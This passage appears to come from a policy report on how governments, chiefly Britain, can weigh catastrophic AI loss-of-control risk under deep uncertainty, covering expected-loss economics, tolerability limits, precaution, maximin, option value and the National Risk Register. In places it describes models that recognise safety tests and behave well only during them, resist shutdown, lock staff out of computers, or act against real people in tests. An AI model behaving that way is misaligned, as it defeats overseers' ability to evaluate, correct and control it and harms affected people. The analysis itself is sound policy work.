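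Drawing loosely on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, Weitzman assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance that it would warm it by more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but argued that an economist who leaves out the extreme cases can't assume that those cases make little difference.

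The expected loss can be infinite even though the number of people is finite, because of the way economists commonly measure welfare. Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and in a widely used formula the harm grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. A tiny chance of total ruin can then outweigh everything else. Weitzman's remedy was to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. This makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends heavily on that value, which is very large and which nobody knows.

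William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to many real problems. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gave a simplified version in which the expected loss is finite only if

2 + k − α > 0

Here k is how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger, so a low k means a fat tail. The parameter α is how strongly people dislike falling towards zero consumption. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people's dislike of ruin is very strong.

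Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat ruin as infinitely bad. If the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, the formula Weitzman used implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies, however, tolerate a tiny chance of disaster when preventing it would be ruinously expensive. When Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption, he found that the tail of their distribution did not seem fat enough for the theorem to hold. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", though he thought economists should keep looking.

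His objection applies to the theorem more than to the worry behind it. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular mathematics.

If officials assign a fixed dollar value to each death, the expected loss from loss of control is finite, because a disaster can't kill more people than there are. The worst outcome can still account for most of that loss. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a bounded loss of control causing $30 billion of damage has a 10 percent chance and extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected loss is $3 billion from the bounded case and $389 billion from the American deaths in the extinction case. A small proportional error in the probability of extinction would therefore change the total more than a large one in the probability of the bounded case.

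Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's theorem concerns how bad a danger is, not what any policy would do about it. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, their severity is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Likewise, a rule that would stop an AI system from closing a country's ports, but would do nothing against superintelligence, should be valued only for the port closures it prevents, not for preventing extinction.

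### Limits on tolerable risk

A safety regulator can declare some risks intolerable instead of putting a monetary value on every outcome. The best-known British limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more, HSE proposed that a probability above 1 in 5,000 a year be considered intolerable. The figure goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after some improvements.

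To extend this limit to larger disasters, the simplest method is to lower the permitted probability in proportion to the number of deaths:

highest tolerable probability per year = 1/5,000 × 50/deaths

The limit for an accident that kills 500 people would then be 1 in 50,000 a year. HSE used this inverse proportion in its guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, which it has since withdrawn. For an event that kills all 69 million people in Britain, the limit would be about 1 in 7 billion a year. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so an event at that limit would probably never have happened in its history.

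AI fails this standard by a wide margin. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100, the lowest of the survey estimates, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, more than 300,000 times the limit. But nuclear weapons would presumably fail too, and no one could ever demonstrate that an AI system passed.

HSE stated that its limit applied directly only to major industrial installations, and might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it to the death of everyone in Britain multiplies the number of deaths by more than a million. The limit also rested on a political judgement about a real place, where people could weigh the danger against the jobs and fuel that came with it. Parliament has not debated what probability of the entire population dying would be tolerable.

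HSE has a separate limit for the risk to one person. A member of the public should not face a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity that serves the wider interest of society, and a chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. The superforecasters' estimate gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the tolerable range. The AI experts' estimate of 3 percent by 2100 gives about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is over the limit. The superforecasters' estimate is therefore tolerable for each individual but far from tolerable for the country, under rules from the same document.

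HSE requires companies to reduce even "tolerable" risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance for chemical sites mentions a suggested upper ratio of cost to benefit of ten to one. If ministers applied that ratio, the £100 million taskforce would only have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11 million to justify its cost. HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors in June 2025, but did not intend to change the principles of the framework.

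Physicists have faced this problem on a larger scale with collider experiments. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a requirement that the chance of an experiment destroying the world be far below 1 in 10^15 a year. It concedes that a cost-benefit analysis might make this look too strict, since the experiments have scientific value. Physicists could argue for such tiny figures from the laws of nature and the Moon's long survival under natural cosmic rays, but AI developers have no similar grounds for claiming a risk that low.

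HSE also accepted that society regards some risks as unacceptable because of their consequences, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Taken literally, that sets no minimum probability, so it has the same difficulty as Sunak's argument in 2023.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this difficulty with a story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But whatever tiny probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds what is in the wallet, and if Pascal always maximises expected value, he has to hand the wallet over.

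Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if, given any certain benefit, it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough one. Imagine that a health minister can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future people. The gamble saves 10,000 people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. A government that always took such gambles would close hospitals to fund one improbable scheme after another, and anyone could direct its spending by describing a large enough disaster.

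Shulman and Thornley take this objection seriously. They think a government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut medical care and pensions to build underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't try it.

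Their own method avoids the trap because it includes a limited number of lives. At $11.8 million per death, a 1-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance that every American dies is worth about $3,900. The mugger has already threatened everyone, so he can't raise that figure by describing a worse disaster unless the government also counts the people who might live over the next million years.

The other reply is that the probabilities at issue are not tiny. Pascal's mugging involves chances like 1 in a trillion, while Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war at about 1 or 2 percent a decade. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Critics who regard all such estimates as guesswork have no basis for calling the probability tiny.

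This reply is incomplete because the formula depends on how much a measure *reduces* the probability, and that reduction can be tiny even if the risk is large. A single safety grant might lower a 1 percent risk by 1 in 100 million. Many public policies have effects this small, however, and few people would call it fanatical to put up one more road sign. Officials can judge the sign by its price and by what many similar signs have achieved, but for AI measures they know the price and have little evidence of past results.

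Ministers could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in a million. That solves the problem of the mugger but creates a new one. If companies released 10,000 AI systems, each with an independent chance of 1 in 2 million of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who examined them one at a time would ignore every one, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.5 percent. A cut-off makes sense only if someone also adds up the risks that fall below it.

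### Thorstad's case that the future is worth less

David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited the volume containing Shulman and Thornley's chapter, argues that people who count future generations usually overstate the value of reducing extinction risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he showed that a high risk can make prevention less valuable than it seems.

Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, and each century it survives is worth the same. It can then expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk is instead only 1 percent per century, humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. The risk returns in the next century, so removing it for one century doesn't secure the millions of years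 that make extinction seem so bad.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through an especially dangerous period, a "time of perils". If the risk is 20 percent in this century but 0.1 percent in each later one, removing this century's risk raises humanity's average survival time from 800 centuries to 1,000. The value of prevention is then 200 times as high. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. Solving loss of control once might be enough if AI stopped changing, because reliable methods would keep working, but more capable systems may need new methods.

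In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that many calculations treat a reduction in total risk over a vast period as something one measure could achieve. Even a small increase in humanity's chance of surviving a million centuries would require keeping the risk extremely low in nearly all of them. He also objects to the assumption that the future population will be as large as space and resources allow, since families in many countries are having fewer children as they grow richer.

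These arguments greatly weaken the case for spending without limit for the distant future. They barely affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation or the main version of Jones's model, neither of which depends on the distant future. To reject those, a critic has to argue that the risk is lower than assumed or that spending would not reduce it much. Thorstad has also addressed the risk itself, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves at an ever faster rate, partly because good ideas get harder to find and some steps in research can't be hurried. AISI's directors acknowledged similar obstacles in their letter, but were less reassured by them.

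## Rules for acting when no probability can be agreed

A government cannot weigh severity against probability without at least a rough estimate of the probability. Ministers might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no estimate for loss of control is reliable, but they would still have to choose a policy, even if they chose to do nothing. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for this situation. All of them require some judgement about likelihood, though some require much less precision than a percentage.

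### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known rules are versions of the precautionary principle, under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which they may not use scientific uncertainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" if damage could be serious or irreversible. Officials still have to judge which measures are cost-effective. Kyle's 2025 argument that Britain could not ignore a risk of unknown extent is close to this version.

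Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 also wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes a risky activity. Some participants at the Bletchley summit suggested a similar burden of proof for AI models in some circumstances.

How strict this rule is depends on what counts as proof. Medicines regulators put the burden of proof on drug companies, and new drugs still reach patients because companies can run trials that satisfy the regulator. AI developers have no such trial for loss of control. If a regulator demanded proof that a model would never resist shutdown, no developer could supply it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Developers could meet a standard based on good behaviour in tests, but an unsafe model could also pass if it recognised the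 tests and behaved well only during them.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Neither version specifies which precaution a government should take, but *maximin* does. A government that follows it compares the worst outcome of each policy, regardless of likelihood, and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

The table below uses invented values, with benefits positive and harms negative. The tests cost a little, and if the danger is real, they let people catch it early enough to limit the damage.

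| Policy | If AI stays controllable | If the danger is real | Worst outcome | Expected value at a 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −2,000 | −2,000 | 79 |
| Compulsory tests | 95 | −500 | −500 | 89 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, a government that maximises expected value chooses the tests at any probability of danger between about 0.3 and 16 percent, so officials who were confident that the probability was in that range would not need an exact figure. A government that follows maximin chooses the pause even if the chance of danger is 1 in a trillion and the benefits of AI are a thousand times larger. Maximin ignores probability, a flaw it shares with Donelan's ranking of AI risks by severity alone.

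*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a milder form of pessimism and separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who can't assign precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give worse outcomes more attention even when they know the probabilities. Better evidence weakens the first reason but not the second.

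Suppose credible estimates of the danger in the table run from 0.1 to 5 percent. An ambiguity-averse government would use the 5 percent estimate. The expected value would be −5 for no new rules, 65 for the tests and 0 for the pause, so the government would choose the tests. It would follow maximin only if it thought the probability could be as high as 100 percent.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin itself is reasonable in some circumstances. He took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

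- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Severe loss of control plausibly meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful for a pause, because people might give up a treatment they will die without. The second condition is much easier to meet if ministers have ruled out a pause and are choosing only between tests and no new rules, since in the table they would then give up only 5 of a possible 100 to avoid most of a catastrophe.

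The fourth condition excludes far-fetched threats, such as an alien invasion. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it warrants precaution. But calling a threat realistic is already a loose judgement about its likelihood. A minister could rely on the quality of the evidence instead, citing the verdict of "weakly plausible" by Uuk and colleagues. But another minister could cite the experts in Annex A who saw few plausible routes to an existential catastrophe, and the two would still be disagreeing about probability.

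Some philosophers doubt that any one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues this against Gardiner, using examples from navigation. A ship can carry lifeboats, post a lookout and keep well clear of rocks, and it would be odd to ask which of these is the strong version of caution. The same could be said of incident reports, tests and an off-switch for AI, which protect against different failures.

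The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended a version limited to the worst cases. When catastrophe is possible, he argued, governments should take precautions against the worst-case scenario. He gave three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for precautions immediately and the benefits lie in the distant future.
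- Risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they do not.

The first reason is a reason to calculate expected loss properly, so someone who rejects all the probabilities can't use it. The second fits climate change better than AI. If AISI's directors are right that AI progress could accelerate sharply as early as 2027, the politicians who adopt precautions may well still be in office when the benefits arrive. Only the third applies specifically to deep uncertainty, and it doesn't settle how much precaution is enough.

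### Keeping the option to act later

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a more precise reason for caution while studying development that permanently destroys a natural area. Their argument applies to anyone who expects to know more later, even if they are neither pessimistic nor averse to risk.

Suppose a dam would be worth £100 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or £180 million if left alone. On average the valley is worth £90 million, so building the dam looks slightly better. Now suppose a survey will establish the valley's value within a year, and that waiting reduces the value of the dam to £95 million. If the valley proves worthless, the government builds the dam and gets £95 million. If not, it keeps the valley and gets £180 million. The average is £137.5 million, which is £37.5 million more than building the dam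 at once would yield.

The gain from waiting comes from being able to choose after learning the survey's result. It disappears if the survey never produces a result, or if the government would build the dam regardless. It would also disappear if engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, because then nobody would need to wait.

The example uses probabilities, but its lesson partly holds without them. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns the lesson into a rule for regulators who lack information about both the size and the likelihood of an irreversible harm. Under this rule, they should pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later, much as an investor pays a small sum for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. How much they should pay still depends on how likely they are to need the option.

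For AI, the option would be the ability to stop or slow development if it began to look too dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but his argument is also meant for governments that see no need for restrictions today.

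Barnett assumes that governments would restrain AI by banning training runs above a certain amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that helps developers get around the limit. People could keep using existing systems. He lists 15 developments that would undermine such a regime, and considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

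The five include the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model, a term that also covers a model that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted such a model might be unable to convince a rival that no copy remained.

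More efficient training methods are also almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only about 1,200 four years from now. At the faster rate, it would need about 28 two years from now. A government can find 100,000 chips in a data centre much more easily than 28 in an office.

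Barnett counts growing dependence on AI among the changes that are difficult to reverse. Passive loss of control also develops through this dependence. Greater dependence makes any later restriction more expensive and less popular, so ministers who promote rapid adoption could be unknowingly giving up some of their option to restrict AI later.

None of these developments has a visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. In the dam example, waiting made sense because the valley would still be there when the survey arrived. With AI, the information could arrive too late to act on. But the point of no return could also be decades away, so the argument gives better support for the claim that delay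 is risky than for any estimate of how risky it is.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures could prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

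The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the two mistakes differently. Governments that act too early now risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting leaves society vulnerable to serious harm. In 2025 waiting was the mistake that might be permanent, but the 2026 wording makes acting too early sound like the one that is hard to undo, since bad rules can be hard to remove. The writers may not have intended this shift.

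Neither edition chooses between the risk of acting too early and the risk of acting too late. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier version by 75 experts, expressly left it to policymakers to judge how much caution ambiguous risks deserve. The 2025 edition mentioned two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. Under one, new evidence of danger triggers specific protective measures. Under the other, developers have to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When the evidence is poor, the first approach lets development continue and the second stops it, so policymakers choosing between them still face largely the same dilemma.

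California Governor Gavin Newsom asked advisers for guidance on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were uncertain whether those who warn of the most extreme risks would prove right, but that if they are right, "the stakes and costs for inaction" are extremely high.

This is a conditional claim, and almost anyone could accept it. By itself it has the same gap as Sunak's argument, because it would hold however unlikely those people were to be right. The report also argues that early choices about a technology are hard to change later, and that the chance to influence them doesn't last.

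The main example is the internet, whose first designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In the 1970s, researchers were already documenting computer crime and calling for better security. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself far more than he intended, he could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines. Officials still mostly responded to individual incidents, and the weaknesses stayed in the design as the internet became commercial.

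The example supports acting early, but it doesn't show that stricter rules in the 1970s would have been worthwhile. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the same early choices made the network open and useful. They also point out that developers can test AI in isolation and control its release more closely than anyone controlled the early internet. The incidents of 2026 have made the claim about isolation less reassuring.

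A government that waits for proof may be waiting for information that a company has reasons to withhold. In the 1950s, tobacco companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about smoking while their own research confirmed the harm. Oil companies later did the same with global warming, which their own research had forecast. Bommasani and colleagues raise these cases without accusing AI companies of the same conduct, but AI companies also know more about their products than anyone else does.

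They also argue that evidence can include theory and simulation as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. The general point is right, but the comparison makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is, because AI forecasting has no comparably well-tested theory behind it.

The recommendations are modest given the stakes. The report favours more openness from companies, checks by independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It does not endorse any particular bill, though California enacted a law with some similar measures later in 2025. Because all these measures produce evidence, they make the option of acting later more valuable.

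### Precaution in both directions

The strong precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the principle "leads in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Better evidence doesn't solve this problem. A government following the principle can't allow the release of a powerful AI model, since the model might escape control. It can't forbid the release either, since people might die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure, and those deaths would be irreversible too.

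The possibility of a rival makes this worse. Suppose one country pauses, another carries on, and the second country's AI system causes the same loss of 2,000 for everyone. The worst outcome of pausing is then −2,000, so maximin no longer gives a reason to pause. If tests at home would not stop the foreign system either, all three policies have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no basis for choosing among them, because it works only when at least one option avoids the catastrophe.

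A country that pauses might also lose military or economic power to a less careful one, which is a major concern in the American government's position. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today. Without an agreement, each government can speed up as a precaution against the other, which leaves both countries less safe.

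Most of this objection doesn't apply to cheap measures that a government can easily reverse, such as testing and reporting. Reporting serious incidents takes some staff time, but it doesn't require a company to delay a medicine or give up a technical lead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, asks policymakers for more "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Ministers could support that whether they consider loss of control very unlikely or imminent.

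Even these measures carry some risk. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and agents in AISI's own tests acted against real people. These incidents are reasons to test more carefully, and perhaps to run fewer of the most dangerous tests, but they hardly justify stopping testing altogether.

The larger difficulty is that reporting and testing do not stop anything by themselves. To keep restraint possible, Barnett also wants governments to track AI chips, limit direct sales to small buyers and control exports of chipmaking machines. He describes the costs as relatively small, which is true compared with halting AI development but not for a company that loses export sales. A country cut off from the machines also has more reason to build its own. If it succeeded, chip production would become less concentrated and harder to monitor.

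Barnett's reasoning also implies that cheap measures protect the option only for a limited time. He warns that governments may lose it if they permit anyone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, because it is difficult to prove that every copy has been deleted. Suppose a company tells the government, as the reporting rules require, that it is about to train a system that could do most AI research by itself. Ministers may be unable to undo the result if they allow the training, but they may permanently lose benefits and a lead over rivals if they forbid it. They could delay the decision for a few months, but that would help only if their rivals waited too. Otherwise they would have to judge which irreversible loss was more likely.

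## How national risk assessments handle it

British officials have to estimate how likely a danger is and give it a score before adding it to the National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies the state prepares for. Loss of control over AI has no score there because the government lists AI as a separate kind of risk and assesses it without probabilities.

### From scenario to score

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 89 risks, including a pandemic, a burst dam and a ship blocking a major port. A department or other government body is responsible for each one, and its officials begin by choosing a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely variations are discounted. Under internal guidance that the UK Covid-19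 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and draw on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk makes the departments' scores comparable.

Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period, which is two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and five years for everything else. They also estimate the harm. They turn both estimates into scores from 1 to 5 and plot the risk on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The 2025 bands are:

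| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Suppose a flood has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening over five years is about 2.5 percent, which gives it a likelihood score of 3. If it would kill 100 people and cost £500 million, it also scores 3 on both of those measures and probably ends up near the middle of the grid.

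Officials rate seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the ratings into one impact score, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The harms include deaths, financial losses, and damage to essential services, the environment, national security and Britain's relations abroad. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and on each risk's page they show the uncertainty with lines extending from the dot that marks the risk.

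The register's likelihood scale gives high scores to low probabilities because every event in the assessment is fairly improbable. A chance of 5 to 25 percent, which the register labels "highly unlikely", scores 4 out of 5. If Sunak had used "unlikely" in the official sense of 25 to 35 percent, complete loss of control would have received the maximum score for likelihood.

### Everything above 1,000 deaths

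The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit. An explosion at a chemical works that killed 1,500 people would score 5 for deaths, and so would human extinction. The government's actual scenarios for chemical sites are milder and get an overall impact score of 3. But it gives a civil nuclear accident a 5 overall, the highest score extinction could get.

Except for the top band, each band's upper limit is five times that of the band below it. If the scale continued upwards at this rate, the death of all 69 million people in Britain would score 11. Deaths in other countries would barely change the score, because officials mainly count harm within Britain.

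The lowest likelihood band hides differences in the same way. The AI experts' 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to just under 0.2 percent in five years, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 0.02 percent. Both score 1, as would a chance of one in a billion. If the chemical explosion and human extinction each had a 0.1 percent chance of happening within five years, the expected loss would be 1.5 deaths for the explosion and 69,000 British deaths for extinction, yet on these measures both would belong in the same square of the grid.

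This matters less than it may seem for the register's main purpose, which is emergency planning. Planners want to know what ambulances, stockpiles and backup generators the country will need, and nobody can plan an emergency response to extinction. The government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or failed services. A rough scale is good enough for that. But it is a bad guide to how much to spend on prevention, because a minister who compared only the scores would miss most of the differences that matter for a tail risk.

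Strict loss of control might not reach the scoring stage, because officials have to discount highly unlikely variations when they choose the scenario, and Sunak had described complete loss of control in roughly those terms. A bounded case could be scored, such as AI agents locking staff out of hospital and port computers for several weeks. The least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues examined would cause about $30 billion of damage, enough for the top economic band if most of it falls on Britain.

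Officials would also have to decide whether an AI system that attacks people counts as malicious. They estimate the likelihood of a malicious risk by combining the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the target's vulnerability. These factors are close to the propensity, capability and environment that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. Intelligence agencies can learn about a terrorist's intentions from messages and informants, but for an AI system they would depend heavily on tests, which the system may recognise as tests. Treating the risk as malicious would also shorten the assessment period from five years to two, which would leave out more of any danger that grows as AI improves.

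### What two inquiries found wrong

In 2021, before ministers had to decide where AI belonged in the assessment, a House of Lords committee objected in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that it was too secretive, covered only the next two years and paid too little attention to how one failure sets off others. The government has since addressed some of these objections. The assessment now covers five years for non-malicious risks, and officials can update the classified assessment whenever the evidence changes. Five years is still short for a risk that might be negligible this decade and serious in the next.

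The Covid-19 inquiry's first report, published in 2024, found a more damaging fault, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on a single scenario, an influenza outbreak, and had concentrated on coping with mass illness when they should also have planned to stop the disease from spreading. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

In the 2025 register the government partly defended the old approach, arguing that any new germ that spreads through the air is likely to behave somewhat like influenza, so a plan for one should be useful against others. But it also said it was changing its worst-case scenarios to include several versions of a risk. In its progress update on the inquiry's recommendations, the government said that the boards overseeing catastrophic risks now meet more often, and that the Cabinet Office has written an internal plan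 for each of those risks, with thresholds for taking charge of the response.

Planning for a single loss-of-control scenario would risk repeating the same mistake. If planners chose an attack by AI agents on the ports and trained cyber teams for it, those teams would be of little help to a ministry that had handed its budget to an AI system and could no longer check the figures. These two scenarios have less in common than influenza and Covid-19, which the same hospitals could treat.

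### AI as a chronic risk

The UK register covers *acute* risks, which are separate events that may need an emergency response. *Chronic* risks erode the economy, security or way of life, usually over a longer time. The government last included them in the register in 2020 and now assesses them separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which accompanies the 2025 register, covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, and the effects of AI's use and capability.

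The clearest official answer on loss of control is in *Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026), a written parliamentary exchange from February. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say whether the next edition would include them, and he gave no likelihood or impact for them, so readers can't compare them with the 89 published risks.

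The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), AI is still a chronic risk. The guide names several new acute risks, including a widespread failure of digital systems, disruption to data centres and similar infrastructure, and a cyberattack on the water supply, but loss of control is not one of them. It mentions AI mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

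Whether a risk is classified as acute or chronic affects what planners do. For an acute risk, officials choose a worst-case scenario, score it and list what responders would need. Local resilience forums, in which police, fire services, councils and others plan together, then use the classified assessment to prepare. For a chronic risk, the government relies mostly on policy changes. Chronic risks also have no impact score, so there is no obvious way for them to qualify for one of the Cabinet Office's plans for catastrophic risks.

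Officials dropped the scores because they thought ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for lasting problems that affect many systems at once. Instead, they review the evidence, hold workshops about possible futures and map how the risks interact. A country's growing dependence on AI doesn't happen on a particular date, so asking for its probability within five years makes little sense. These methods are therefore a sensible way to study passive loss of control, though they suit a sudden break-out much less well.

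The timetable is also a poor fit for AI. The government describes the *Chronic Risks Analysis* as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, whereas it can update acute risks at any time. That delay may be acceptable for antibiotic resistance, but AI changed a great deal just between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the register.

The analysis includes instructions for organisations that want to run their own workshops. Participants combine several chronic risks into a story and follow it from one year ahead to twenty years or more. In the sample story, AI helps criminals design better ransomware while firms can't find enough people to defend their computers. The instructions tell participants not to reject ideas as too improbable, which suits tail risks. They also warn against overly utopian or dystopian thinking, and suggest turning to the other side if a discussion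 heads for either extreme. This advice probably improves a workshop about jobs or skills, but in a workshop about catastrophe it could steer people away from the case they need to consider.

The government lists climate change as a chronic risk, but floods, droughts and heatwaves each have their own entry among the acute risks. It could treat AI the same way, listing dependence on AI as a chronic risk and a large incident involving AI agents as an acute one. The government already said in its 2025 register that AI has implications for both kinds of risk, and since 2026 departments have had to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. AI can therefore already raise the score for a cyberattack on a hospital. This approach covers cases where people use AI as a weapon, but it could miss an incident in which nobody ordered the attack.

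Deep uncertainty is not a decisive reason to leave such an incident off the grid, because officials could show the uncertainty by drawing very long lines from its dot. Lines across most of the grid wouldn't help anyone set a budget, but they would show the public how little is known, and listing the incident would give one department the job of preparing for it.

### Planning without probabilities

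The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids the scoring problem by describing five futures and expressly leaving out how likely each one is. The office produced it with AISI and the science department so that officials across government could test their policies against the same futures.

The office built the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five questions that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how safe it would be. Each question had two extreme answers, which made 32 combinations. The team removed those that contradicted themselves or seemed implausible, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the office rewrote the evidence and added the effect on jobs as a sixth question.

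In the two slower futures, AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks by 2030. In the middle two, it matches most people at most such tasks. The fifth, "Take-Off", is closest to Sunak's fears. In it, AI outperforms human experts at virtually every mental task, companies and countries neglect safety as they race each other, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

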